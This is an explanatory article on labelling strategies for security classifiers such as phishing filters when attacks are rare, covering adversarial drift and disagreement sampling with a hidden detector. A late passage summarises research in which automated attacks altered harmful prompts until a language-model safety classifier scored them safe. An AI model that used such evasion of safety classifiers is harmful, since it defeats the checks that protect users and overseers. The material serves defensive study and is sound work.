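# Choosing which samples to label when attacks on a classifier are rare

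## A deployed classifier, its attackers and a limited supply of labels

A security classifier, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner or a filter for fraudulent web pages, sorts incoming items into attacks and legitimate samples by a rule derived from past examples. Attackers keep changing what they send, so operators have to retrain these classifiers on recent samples whose true class somebody has verified. Verification takes expert time, and attacks are a small minority of most traffic, so an operator who picks samples at random spends nearly all of that time on legitimate ones. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), Sethi and Kantardzic instead proposed running a second model that attackers cannot observe and spending up to half of the expert's effort on samples that the two models classify differently.

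### A phishing-page filter

A phishing page imitates the site of a bank, shop or other known brand to collect passwords and payment details. A filter in the browser checks each page before the user reaches it. The filter takes the page's address and HTML code, outputs a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the page if the score is above a threshold. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of about 617,000 web pages, states that such a filter must almost never block a legitimate site and must decide within a few hundred milliseconds, which is too little time for a person to inspect the page.

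The filter is the primary model, the classifier whose decisions users and attackers see. Pages reach it without labels to show whether they are attacks, and its output is only a guess. To learn a page's true class, the operator has to consult an oracle, the person or system whose label is treated as true. For phishing pages, the oracle is usually an analyst who opens the page and looks at it. The labelling budget is the number of samples the oracle can label in one round, and it is small. When Dalton and colleagues cleaned their dataset, they typically allowed one to three hours of an annotator's time. To label more pages in that time, they applied the annotator's verdict on one representative page to all the pages most similar to it.

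The attack rate, written π, is the share of incoming samples that are attacks. Several published test sets for phishing detectors contain as many phishing pages as legitimate ones. Phishing pages are rarer in real traffic, so Dalton and colleagues built benchmarks with attack rates between 0.05% (one page in 2,000) and 5%.

### Adversarial drift

An attacker can submit a page to the filter like any other user, see whether it passes, change it and try again. Sethi and Kantardzic simulate this in two phases. During exploration, the attacker starts from one sample, generates variants at varying distances from it, submits them, and keeps those that the primary model classifies as legitimate. During exploitation, the attacker forms weighted averages of the kept samples and adds small changes, producing a large and varied batch of attacks that should also pass. They ran the simulation on a public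 dataset of 11,055 phishing and legitimate pages, in a stream where half of the samples were attacks. A model that was never retrained averaged 68.9% accuracy over the stream, while one with access to every sample's true label, which no real operator has, averaged 93.8%.

In machine learning, concept drift is any change in the data that a model faces. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) defines it as a change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of a sample's features x and its class y. This includes changes with harmless causes, such as a new web technology that alters the code of ordinary pages. Adversarial drift is the narrower case in which attackers change their attack samples to get past the deployed classifier.

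Sethi and Kantardzic distinguish adversarial drift by three features. First, the attack class changes while legitimate samples stay the same. Second, the changes depend on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn about it before they try to evade it. A filter that relies on the wording of addresses will provoke different changes from one that relies on logos. Third, attackers make the changes to lower the classifier's performance, so a change that causes no additional errors does not matter.

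The first of these marks has a consequence for anyone who hopes to notice the drift by watching traffic as a whole. Let p_L(x) be the distribution of features among legitimate samples and p_A(x) the distribution among attacks. The traffic as a whole then follows

P(x) = (1 − π) · p_L(x) + π · p_A(x).

If only p_A changes, the probability of any set of samples can change by at most the attack rate π. If π is 1%, attackers could replace all their attacks and that probability would change by no more than one percentage point.

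In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) went through pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Of these, 25 altered the styling of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it or other parts of the page. Such tricks interfere with software that extracts text from images, so attackers clearly adapt to classifiers. But phishers have used these tricks for decades and may not have developed them by probing this detector. Probing it would have been slow, because an attacker would have had to subscribe to the detector vendor's product, fetch the phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

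Probing works when feedback is quick. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a phishing probability for every submission, and four teams got all ten pages past all seven, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The attacker in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulation, who gets an answer to every probe, therefore resembles the user of an open online service more than a phisher facing a blocklist.

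*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) uses "adversarial concept drift" differently, for poisoning, in which attackers inject crafted samples so that a learning system adapts to a change that is not real. Sethi and Kantardzic use the term for attacks that leave the training data alone and evade a classifier already in service.

### Precision, recall and f-measure

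Whether a classifier's performance has fallen depends on how it is measured. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 pages arrive, 50 of them phishing (π = 5%), and a filter handles them as follows.

| | Blocked | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate pages | 20 | 930 | 950 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here (40 + 930) / 1,000 = 97%. A filter that accepts every page stops no attacks, but its accuracy is only two percentage points lower, at 95%, because it is correct on all 950 legitimate pages.

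Precision and recall leave out the large number of correctly accepted pages. Precision is the share of blocked pages that really are attacks, 40 / 60 ≈ 0.67. Recall is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, 40 / 50 = 0.80. The f-measure combines the two as their harmonic mean:

f = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, so a filter needs both high precision and high recall to get a high f-measure. A filter that blocked every page would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Its f-measure would be about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.53. The filter that accepts everything has a recall of 0 and, by convention, an f-measure of 0. Sethi and Kantardzic use accuracy when attacks and legitimate samples are equally common and the f-measure when attacks are the minority.

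Precision, and the f-measure with it, also depends on the attack rate. For a filter with recall r that wrongly blocks a share q of legitimate pages,

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·q).

The filter in the table has r = 0.80 and q ≈ 2.1%. If attacks become ten times rarer, its precision drops from 0.67 to 0.16 even though the filter hasn't changed. Dalton and colleagues measured the same effect on real pages. With recall held at 90%, the precision of their best model was 97% when attacks made up 24% of the pages, 86% at an attack rate of 5%, 54% at 1% and 9% at 0.05%. Because the f-measure depends on precision, it is hard to interpret without the attack rate.

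### One round of maintenance

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) divides defences into two kinds. Proactive defences increase the effort an attacker needs to evade the classifier, and reactive defences shorten the time between a successful attack and the repair. Labels are the main expense of reactive defences. The round of maintenance described next comes from Sethi and Kantardzic's framework, though much of it would look similar in other systems.

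It begins with a suspicion, which should cost no labels. A hidden detector, a second classifier whose outputs never leave the system, processes every sample alongside the primary model. The system keeps a running average D of how often the two differ:

D_t = λ·D_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·d_t,

where d_t is 1 if the models give sample t different classes and 0 if they agree. The weight λ is (N − 1)/N for a chunk of N samples. With N = 500, each new sample moves the average by one five-hundredth of the gap between them. The normal level of D comes from the training data: the operator splits it into ten parts, trains both models on nine, records their disagreement on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has had its turn. The ten results give a mean and a standard deviation. The system suspects drift when D departs from the mean by more than a set number of standard deviations, which Sethi and Kantardzic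 put at 3 for balanced streams and 1.5 for streams in which attacks are rare.

The system then stores the next samples, unlabelled, as they arrive. In the experiments with rare attacks, it stores 500. The oracle labels some of them, and the operator compares the primary model's performance on these labelled samples with its normal level. If performance has fallen by more than the permitted margin, the drift is confirmed. The operator then retrains both models on the newly labelled samples, computes new normal levels, and returns to watching D. If performance has not fallen that far, the suspicion was a false alarm and the labels were wasted.

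In a balanced stream, Sethi and Kantardzic have the oracle label all 500 samples, so no selection is needed. In their tightest setting, the budget covers only 25. Which 25 to label is an open question, and it matters because the same labels are used to confirm the drift and to retrain the models. If the 25 include no attacks, they can't be used to estimate the primary model's recall, and retraining on them adds no information about the new attacks.

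### Active learning, pools and streams

In active learning, a rule based on the current models chooses which samples to label. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives its central hypothesis as the claim that a learning algorithm will perform better with less training data if it can choose that data. The usual baseline is random labelling, which draws samples uniformly from those available. In one of Settles's examples, a model separates two clouds of 200 points each. It reaches an accuracy of 0.7 with 30 randomly chosen labels and 0.9 with 30 labels on the points it is least certain about. The gain is smaller in a test on 2,000 newsgroup messages about baseball or hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels is 0.73 with random labelling and 0.81 with active learning.

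In both examples the classes were the same size, so random labelling supplied plenty of each, and the gain came from picking more informative points. When only 1% of samples are attacks, a selection rule must first find some attacks.

The rule also has to suit how samples become available. In a stream, samples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request a label for each. In a pool, the learner can compare all the samples before choosing any. IEEE's *Active learning* calls the pool the most common arrangement in practice. A maintenance round involves both, because the primary model has to accept or reject each page as it arrives, but the choice of which to label can wait until all 500 samples have been collected.

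While the pool fills, new attacks keep getting past the primary model. Dalton and colleagues found that a phishing page is often gone, or replaced by a takedown notice, before a program can copy it, so if the pool stored only addresses, the analyst would be labelling the wrong content. Settles notes that researchers usually treat the pool as fixed, but here it stays fixed for one round at most. Once the primary model has been repaired, attackers have a new classifier to get past, and the next pool will contain different attacks.

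The commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied uses active learning. Its confidence score is used both to block pages and to select pages for the company's analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed on 9,174 that it could not classify confidently. The researchers had to look through about 4,600 of those to find their 100 evasive pages. The rest of the 4,600 may well have included ordinary phishing, so 100 in 4,600 can't be taken as the share of attacks. Many of the pages they discarded, however, were merely unfamiliar, for example because they showed a brand's new logo.

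## What random labelling yields when attacks are rare

If an operator can label 25 of 500 stored samples and picks them at random, the expected number of attacks among them depends only on the attack rate and the number of labels.

### The expected number of attacks and the chance of none

A randomly drawn sample is an attack with probability π, so n draws contain nπ attacks on average. With 25 labels and an attack rate of 5%, that is 1.25. The number varies from round to round, and some rounds contain no attacks at all. One draw gives a legitimate sample with probability 1 − π, and n draws give nothing but legitimate samples with probability

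P(no attack) = (1 − π)^n.

When 5% of samples are attacks, a round of 25 random labels includes no attacks about 28% of the time (0.95^25). Another 36% of rounds include exactly one attack, and only 13% include three or more.

The formula assumes that the pool is drawn at random from the traffic. If the pool contains exactly 25 attacks among its 500 samples, each legitimate sample drawn slightly raises the share of attacks among those left, and the chance of finding no attacks falls to 27%.

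At an attack rate of 0.1%, 25 randomly chosen samples contain 0.025 attacks on average, and 97.5% of rounds find none. Even labelling the whole pool of 500 samples would find no attack 61% of the time, because the pool would contain none. No selection rule can find an attack in such a pool, so the operator has to store a larger one.

To have a 95% chance of labelling at least one attack, the operator needs (1 − π)^n to be no more than 0.05, which gives

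n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − π).

For small attack rates this is close to 3/π, so an attack rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many labels.

| Attack rate | Average number of attacks in 25 labels | Chance that 25 labels include none | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | below 0.001% | 5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 78% | 299 |
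| 0.1% | 0.025 | 97.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 99.75% | 29,956 |

These figures count all attacks, including those the primary model already blocks, but the attacks that got through are the most important ones for retraining. In the earlier phishing filter example, these were 10 of the 1,000 pages (1%), and labelling 25 pages at random would miss all 10 about 78% of the time. Sampling only from accepted pages barely helps, because 10 out of 940 is still about 1%.

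### Attack rates in real traffic

Measured attack rates differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on the traffic and on what the operator counts as an attack. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reports that its own detection system classified 5.6% of the emails it analysed in 2025 as malicious, with the share mostly between 4% and 6% during the year. The share jumped in October, probably because the company had improved its classifier, so the figure reflects the detector as well as the traffic.

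Wider definitions that include spam give much higher rates. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that one in three of the 3.1 billion emails it covers from January 2026 was either malicious or unwanted spam. According to IT-Online, data from the security company Kaspersky put spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. At that rate, labelling 25 random emails would yield about 11 spam messages, compared with one or two malicious emails at Cloudflare's rate.

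Cloudflare blocked or limited 6.2% of the web traffic on its network in 2025, but this includes traffic that customers turned away for their own reasons, for example by blocking a whole country. It stopped 3.3% either as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to make it unavailable, or under its managed firewall rules. Attacks also come in bursts that a yearly average doesn't show. In July, a campaign aimed mainly at one customer's domain caused a large rise in blocked traffic. A pool may contain plenty of attacks if it fills during such a campaign and hardly any if it fills a week later.

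Fraudulent payments are far rarer. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, combines the fraud figures that payment providers in the European Economic Area must report. In 2024, about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments were fraudulent, a rate of 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote card payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for other card payments. For credit transfers it was 0.002%. Bank of Italy figures for the second half of 2025, reported by Il Sole 24 Ore, are of the same order, at 0.010% of transactions and 0.012% of instant transfers.

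The payment figures depend on somebody recognising and reporting the fraud. They count only payments that went through, so they probably leave out many attempts that a bank's screening stopped. Taken at face value, they mean a bank would need to label about 4,400 randomly chosen remote card payments for a 95% chance of including at least one fraudulent one, and about 150,000 credit transfers for the same chance.

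The share of traffic a detector flags is a particularly poor estimate of attack rates this low. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate samples flags 4.95% of traffic when the true attack rate is 5%. That estimate is close only because the missed attacks and false alarms nearly cancel out. When the true rate is 0.1%, the same detector flags 1.08% of traffic, nearly eleven times the true rate.

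### Missing a family of attacks

Attacks fall into families, groups that work in a similar way and so look similar to a classifier. One family of phishing pages might blur the brand's logo, while another alters the wording of the address. If a family makes up a share s of all attacks, its share of the traffic is s·π, and the chance that n random labels miss it is

P(family missed) = (1 − s·π)^n.

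When 5% of samples are attacks, a round of 25 random labels includes no attacks 28% of the time, and it misses a family that makes up a tenth of the attacks 88% of the time. If the attacks consisted of ten equal families, an average round would include samples from only 1.2 of them. A 95% chance of labelling at least one sample from each family would take about 1,050 labels, twice as many as there are samples in the pool.

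Real families differ in size. According to the EBA and ECB, stolen card details accounted for around 65% of fraudulent remote card payments in 2024, counterfeit cards for 12%, and payments that fraudsters manipulated cardholders into making for 2%. These are reporting categories, and a classifier might group the cases differently. Still, a payment made by a manipulated cardholder is likely to look different from one made with stolen details. About 1.4 in every 100,000 remote card payments involve this kind of manipulation, so it would take around 220,000 random labels to have a 95% chance of including one.

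The shares also change quickly. Fraudsters manipulated the payer in 55% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Under adversarial drift, the most important family may be one that attackers have only just developed, and it may still be a small share of attacks when the operator draws the sample.

### Retraining on very few attacks

Training a classifier means choosing parameters that minimize its total error on the labelled samples. If 24 of those samples are legitimate and one is an attack, a model that accepts everything is wrong only once in 25, and training gains little from correcting that error.

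The usual remedy is reweighting, which counts the error on each labelled attack w times. If ℓ(x) is the model's error on sample x, training then minimises

L = Σ ℓ(x) over labelled legitimate samples + w · Σ ℓ(x) over labelled attacks.

With w = 24, the single attack counts as much as all the legitimate samples together. Oversampling does the same by putting 24 copies of the attack into the training set. Either way, the boundary between the two classes moves towards the legitimate side, so the model blocks more samples that resemble the known attack, and probably more legitimate ones. If the oracle mislabelled that one sample, the error also counts 24 times.

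The second sum includes only attacks that the oracle has labelled, so a family without a labelled member adds nothing to it, however large w is. The retrained model will catch that family only if its members resemble attacks that the oracle has labelled, or attacks that the model still recognises from earlier training. Creating artificial attacks by blending known ones has the same limit, because the blends lie between attacks that the operator already has.

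The gap can carry over into later rounds if the retrained model helps to choose the next samples. In *Unsupervised Learning of Distributional Properties can Supplement Human Labeling*, Kongmanee, Chignell and colleagues (2023) studied how to find the rare emails that leak an organisation's confidential data. They warn that a model trained on few labels may miss whole regions of the data or an entire class. Rare cases can form small clusters far from the boundary where the model's predictions are uncertain, so a rule that selects only uncertain samples may never reach them. Their method therefore uses its early labels on the centres of sparse clusters, which it can locate without any labels.

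An experiment on text classification comes close to testing how far oversampling can help. In *Class Balancing for Efficient Active Learning in Imbalanced Datasets*, Fairstein, Karnin and colleagues (2024) took four public collections of text, such as news items and film reviews, and made one category in each the rare class. They trained a language model on texts labelled in five rounds of 50, and repeated the rare examples until they made up at least a quarter of the training set. When the rare class was one text in 50, a random round contained one rare example on average, and 36% of first rounds would contain none, by the formula above.

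Oversampling did not make up for this. When Fairstein and colleagues started without any labelled examples, the final results varied widely between runs. For one selection method, the confidence intervals were at least 1.5 times, and sometimes more than ten times, as wide as when it started with a few examples of each class. The researchers attributed much of this variation to the time it took to find a handful of rare examples, and reported that many runs failed because they never found enough. In their main experiments, they started every run with five examples of each class.

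Fairstein and colleagues also found that labelling more rare examples does not guarantee a better model. When one text in 1,000 belonged to the rare class, they compared ordinary selection methods with versions weighted to find more of that class. Their proposed weighting raised the rare class's share of the labelled texts from 1% to 5%, but the AUC (the probability that the model scores a random rare-class text above a random other text) fell from 0.81 to 0.78. They suggest that the additional examples may have been too similar to one another to be useful. If so, a selection rule that keeps returning attacks from one family would find many attacks but leave the model poorly prepared for other families.

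The rare classes in this experiment were topics and sentiments, and nobody was trying to evade the model. The researchers also didn't withhold one family from training and then test the model on it. The claim that oversampling cannot supply a missing family is therefore based mainly on how the training error is calculated, and the failed runs support it only indirectly.

### Where random labelling works well

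Random labelling needs no model, so an operator can use it before there is a classifier to guide the choice, or after an attack has made the existing classifier unreliable. It also doesn't favour known types of attack. A new attack family is as likely to appear in the sample as an old one of the same size, whereas a rule that looks for samples resembling past attacks may miss the new family. Operators can also use the same labels to measure the classifier's performance without correcting for how they chose the samples.

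When attacks are common, a cleverer rule can improve little on random labelling. At an attack rate of 50%, five random labels give at least a 95% chance of finding an attack, and 25 contain 12 or 13 attacks on average. In the balanced streams of Sethi and Kantardzic, random labelling did about as well as disagreement sampling. Fairstein and colleagues also found almost no difference on balanced data between their weighted methods, which averaged 90.1% accuracy, and the unweighted ones, which averaged 90.3%.

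Random selection also did well in Fairstein and colleagues' experiment when the rare class was one text in 1,000. It had the highest AUC of the unweighted methods, ahead of three established active-learning algorithms. They attribute this to the model having learned too little from so few rare examples to guide the selection. To do better than random labelling at such rates, an operator therefore needs information beyond the few attacks labelled since the drift began.

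## How disagreement between two models picks the samples to label

When attackers have just changed their methods, the operator has almost no labelled examples of the new attacks, but the old training data still hold plenty of information about legitimate samples. Sethi and Kantardzic keep some of that information out of the deployed model. In their Predict-Detect design, the deployed model, called the primary model, is trained on one half of the features, and a hidden detector is trained on the other half. An attacker who works out how to pass the primary model has learned nothing about the second half, so the hidden detector may still flag the new attacks. Samples that the two models classify differently are therefore a good place to look for attacks.

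### Dividing the features

Some systems have an obvious dividing line. A login that checks both a face and a fingerprint can give the face to one model and the fingerprint to the other. Most datasets have no such line, and a random division might put nearly all the useful features in one half. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore rank the features first, using the F-value from analysis of variance:

F = variation between the class averages / variation within the classes.

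A feature scores high if its average value differs greatly between attacks and legitimate samples and it varies little within each class. The system ranks the features by score and alternates them between the two models, so one gets the first, third and fifth, the other gets the second and fourth, and so on.

Before training the primary model, the system overwrites the hidden detector's features with a default value, such as 0 or an empty string, in every training sample. A feature that never varies can't help separate the classes, so the model learns to ignore it. Likewise, the system overwrites the primary model's features before training the hidden detector. Both models can then process complete samples, and attackers, who also submit complete samples, can't tell from the input format which features matter. The system outputs only the primary model's decision.

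The two models can have unequal shares of the important features. Sethi and Kantardzic tried hiding 10%, 25% and 50% of these features. On the phishing pages, average accuracy over the stream stayed between 91% and 93%. The largest drop was on artificial data, from 96% with 10% hidden to 88% with 50% hidden. Hiding only 10% caused false alarms on two of the four datasets, and they recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

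### A two-feature example

Suppose each sample has two features, X1 and X2, which can each be 0 or 1. The known legitimate sample is (1, 1) and the known attack is (0, 0), so either feature alone is enough to separate them.

A strict filter might accept only samples in which both features are 1. An attacker who keeps probing will eventually find (1, 1), which is identical to the legitimate sample. No model that uses these two features can then tell the two apart, however many labels the operator buys. Accepting samples in which either feature is 1 has the same weakness, because probing still reveals that both features affect the decision, and a careful attacker will set both to 1.

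If the primary model checks only X1, the attacker learns that X1 must be 1. But (1, 0) and (1, 1) both pass, so probing can't reveal the right value for X2, which the hidden detector checks.

| Sample (X1, X2) | Primary model | Hidden detector | In the disagreement region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | legitimate | legitimate | no |
| (1, 0) | legitimate | attack | yes |
| (0, 1) | attack | legitimate | yes |
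| (0, 0) | attack | attack | no |

An attacker who changes X1 and leaves X2 alone sends (1, 0), which passes the primary model but falls in the region where the two models disagree. If the attacker also sets X2 at random, the sample gets past both models half the time.

Withholding features from the primary model makes it easier to evade, but the attacks that get through are easier to notice and to retrain against. Sethi and colleagues calculate the effect on evasion for any number of binary features. With ten features, a model that requires the legitimate value for all ten accepts one random probe in 1,024, and that probe is an exact copy of the legitimate sample. A model that checks a single feature accepts 512 in 1,024, only one of which is an exact copy.

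### The disagreement score and the alarm

The alarm depends on the running average D described earlier, the share of recent samples on which the models differ. It goes off when

|D_t − D_ref| > θ·σ_ref,

where D_ref and σ_ref are the mean and standard deviation from the training data and θ sets the sensitivity.

Suppose that 500 samples include 25 attacks, and that the two models disagree on 23 of the attacks and 12 of the 475 legitimate samples. The share of attacks on which they disagree is a = 23/25 = 0.92, and the corresponding share of legitimate samples is b = 12/475 ≈ 0.025. Overall, they disagree on 35 of the 500 samples, or 7%.

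Before the attackers adapted, both models would have recognised most attacks, so we assume D was about 2.5%. If each tenth of the training data contains 500 samples, chance variation alone makes σ_ref about 0.7 percentage points. At θ = 1.5, the alarm goes off once D has risen by about one percentage point. With the weighting described earlier (N = 500), the alarm takes around 130 samples on average to go off, of which six or seven are attacks. At θ = 3, it takes around 310 samples.

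The quicker setting also produces more false alarms. Even in quiet periods, D has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so it occasionally crosses a threshold one point away.

Very rare attacks are a more serious problem. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the same change in the attackers' methods raises D by only 0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of the distance to the threshold. For a rise that small to exceed 1.5 standard deviations, the operator would need about 70,000 samples in each tenth of the training data and a running average over a similar number. Otherwise, something other than D has to trigger labelling rounds, such as customer complaints or a fixed schedule.

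The condition uses the absolute difference, so a fall in D also triggers the alarm. D could fall if earlier attacks had caused some disagreement and attackers switched to ones that evade both models. The disagreement region would then be a poor place to look for the new attacks.

### The selection rule and its yield

After the alarm, the system sorts the stored pool by whether the two models agree on each sample. It then picks at random from the samples they disagree on until it has used half the labelling budget or none are left. It uses the rest of the budget on random picks from the samples they agree on. Sethi and Kantardzic include this second group partly to supply legitimate samples for retraining and partly to check that the legitimate class hasn't changed. They report that this rule gives a higher f-measure than random labelling when attacks are rare.

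The yield inside the region follows from a, b and the attack rate π. Out of all incoming samples, a share π·a are attacks that cause disagreement, and a share (1 − π)·b are legitimate samples that cause it. The yield is the first share divided by the total:

yield = π·a / (π·a + (1 − π)·b).

In the example, 23 of the 35 samples in the region are attacks, or 66%. If the operator uses 12 of the 25 labels inside the region, they find 12 × 0.66 ≈ 7.9 attacks on average. The other 13 labels go to the 465 samples outside, which include only two attacks, and add about 0.06. The total is about eight attacks per round, compared with 1.25 for random labelling. Random labelling would find no attacks in more than a quarter of rounds. Disagreement sampling would find none only if the 12 samples picked from the region were its 12 legitimate ones, which has a chance of less than one in 800 million.

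It is easier to see how the yield depends on the attack rate by rewriting the formula in terms of odds:

(attacks : legitimate samples in the region) = (π : 1 − π) × a/b.

Sampling from the region multiplies the odds of drawing an attack by a/b, which is about 36 here. Odds of 1 to 19 become almost 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 27. The next table keeps a and b fixed and uses 12 labels inside the region and 13 outside.

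| Attack rate | Yield inside the region | Attacks found with 25 labels, disagreement sampling | Attacks found with 25 labels, random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 80% | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 66% | 7.9 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 27% | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.025 |
| 0.01% | 0.36% | 0.044 | 0.0025 |

At an attack rate of 50%, disagreement sampling gains almost nothing over random labelling, because half of the labels go to samples outside the region where the models disagree, and few of those are attacks. At 0.1%, it finds about 17 times as many attacks as random labelling, yet about 65% of rounds still find none. Most samples in the region are then legitimate. For attacks to outnumber them, the share of legitimate samples on which the models disagree (b) must be smaller than about π·a, where π is the attack rate and a is the share of attacks on which they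 disagree. With a = 0.92 and an attack rate of 0.1%, the models could disagree on no more than about one legitimate sample in 1,090.

### What attackers learn from the primary model

Setting a to 0.92 assumes that attackers who have learned to pass the primary model almost never pass the hidden detector by luck. Sethi and colleagues tested a similar assumption on five datasets. They withheld a random half of the features, trained the defender's model on the rest and let a simulated attacker probe it. The attacker discarded probes that seemed to have passed narrowly. They then checked how many of the resulting attacks would also pass a model trained on the withheld half.

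| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with half | Attacks that pass the visible model | Attacks that pass the hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements (people or bots) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Handwritten digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

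Between a third and two thirds of the attacks also passed the hidden model, so a is roughly 0.33 to 0.68. The two-feature example predicts some of this success for an attacker who fills in the unknown features at random. Correlated features may also contribute, since copying one feature can also copy the value of another.

With π at 5% and b still at 2.5%, the yield drops from 66% to between 41% and 59%, so 12 labels in the region would still find five to seven attacks. The loss outside the region is more serious. If a is 0.33, both models miss about 17 of the 25 attacks. The 13 labels used outside the region would find 0.46 of these on average, whereas 25 labels spread at random over the whole pool would find 0.85. Disagreement sampling is therefore worse than random labelling at finding the attacks that both models miss.

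Withholding features still made the attacks easier to notice. Sethi and colleagues also measured how many successful attacks fell where the members of a separate 50-model ensemble were nearly evenly split. When the defender's model used all the features, the careful attacker kept this share at 22% or less on every dataset. With half the features withheld, the share rose to 56% on phishing pages and 65% on one of the digit datasets, but reached only 7.5% on mouse movements. Withholding features also lowered the deployed model's accuracy, as the table shows. The loss was 3.7 percentage points on phishing pages, and it would apply on ordinary days as well as during attacks.

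The same effect can appear when both models use the same features. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied classifiers that screen prompts to a language model for harmful requests. An automated attack altered harmful prompts until one classifier scored 49 of them as safe. Comparison with Llama Guard, a second classifier that read the same text but that the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 (76%), and the best single alternative flagged 94%. Leong found no strong evidence that the benefit came from differences in architecture, but the test included only four models and could have missed such an effect.

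These attackers didn't know about the second classifier. Leong also simulated attackers who knew about it and tried to get past both models at once. The result depended heavily on the pair of models, with the defence stopping the attack on 70% of prompts for one pair and 30% for another, in tests on about 20 prompts. An operator who relies on a high value of a therefore also assumes that attackers don't have access to the hidden detector or a close substitute.

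Retraining can also expose the hidden features. After an attack, the operator can rank the features again and redivide them between the models. This adapts the models to the new data but moves some hidden features into the primary model, where attackers can probe them. Keeping the old division protects the hidden features but may leave a model with features that no longer separate the classes. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations of five successive attacks, redividing the features gave an average accuracy about two percentage points higher than keeping the old division. It also produced exactly five alarms on every dataset, compared with up to seven under the old division. They still advise keeping the old division for as long as it performs adequately, because a patient attacker could combine what they learned from successive versions, though they knew of no documented attack of that kind.

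### Two sources of evidence in one set of features

Predict-Detect needs enough useful features for two models. Sethi and Kantardzic checked whether five security datasets had enough by ranking the features, dealing them out to two or more linear classifiers and recording the accuracy of the weakest. The datasets were the mouse movements (CAPTCHA), the phishing pages, two email collections and NSL-KDD, which contains records of normal and hostile network connections.

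| Dataset | Features | One model with all features | Weaker of two models | Weakest of three models | Most models possible within a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 9 |
| Phishing | 46 | 96.3% | 92.1% | 88.2% | 3 |
| Spam | 499 | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 10 |
| SpamAssassin | 499 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 10 |
| NSL-KDD | 122 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.1% | 4 |

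Using two models is clearly feasible on all five datasets. The email collections, with 499 features each, lose less than one percentage point when divided in two. Phishing pages lose the most, at 4.2 points, and phishing is also the application for which earlier sections cover the consequences of wrong decisions in most detail.

Both halves of the features can produce accurate models without containing independent evidence. For example, the length of a web page's address and the number of characters after the domain name are correlated and probably have similar F-values, so they sit next to each other in the ranking, and dealing alternately gives one to each model. Both models will be accurate, but they rely on nearly the same information, so an attacker who shortens the address to pass the primary model also helps the page get past the hidden detector.

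The accuracy test can't detect this, because both models can score well on duplicated evidence. In the more relevant check, on attacks against withheld features, the hidden model missed a third or more of the attacks in three of the five datasets. That experiment divided the features at random, so it doesn't measure how well dealing them out alternately works. For strongly correlated features, Sethi and Kantardzic suggest grouping the features into clusters before dividing them, but they didn't test this in their framework. An operator could check a division directly by taking recent attacks that got past the primary model and counting how many the hidden model flags.

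### Disagreement over legitimate samples

The yield depends as much on b as on a, and the feature-splitting results give a rough idea of how large b could be. On phishing pages, both models were about 92% accurate, so each was wrong on about 8% of samples. If they made their mistakes independently, one would be right and the other wrong on

2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 15%

of samples. Assume that legitimate pages are no different in this respect, and take a = 0.53 from the test on withheld features. At an attack rate of 5%, the yield is then about 16%, a quarter of the figure in the running example. On mouse movements, where each model was wrong at most 0.2% of the time, they could disagree on no more than 0.4% of samples. With a = 0.35, the yield would be about 82%. Disagreement sampling may therefore work very well on one dataset and only moderately on another, even when attacks are equally common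 in both.

These are rough estimates, since the models may make more mistakes on one class than on the other. Models that draw on separate evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes, so they catch more of each other's missed attacks but also disagree more often about legitimate samples, which raises b. Making both models more accurate on legitimate samples lowers b, as does having the hidden detector flag a sample only when it is quite sure. The second option also lowers a, but it can still be worthwhile when attacks are very rare.

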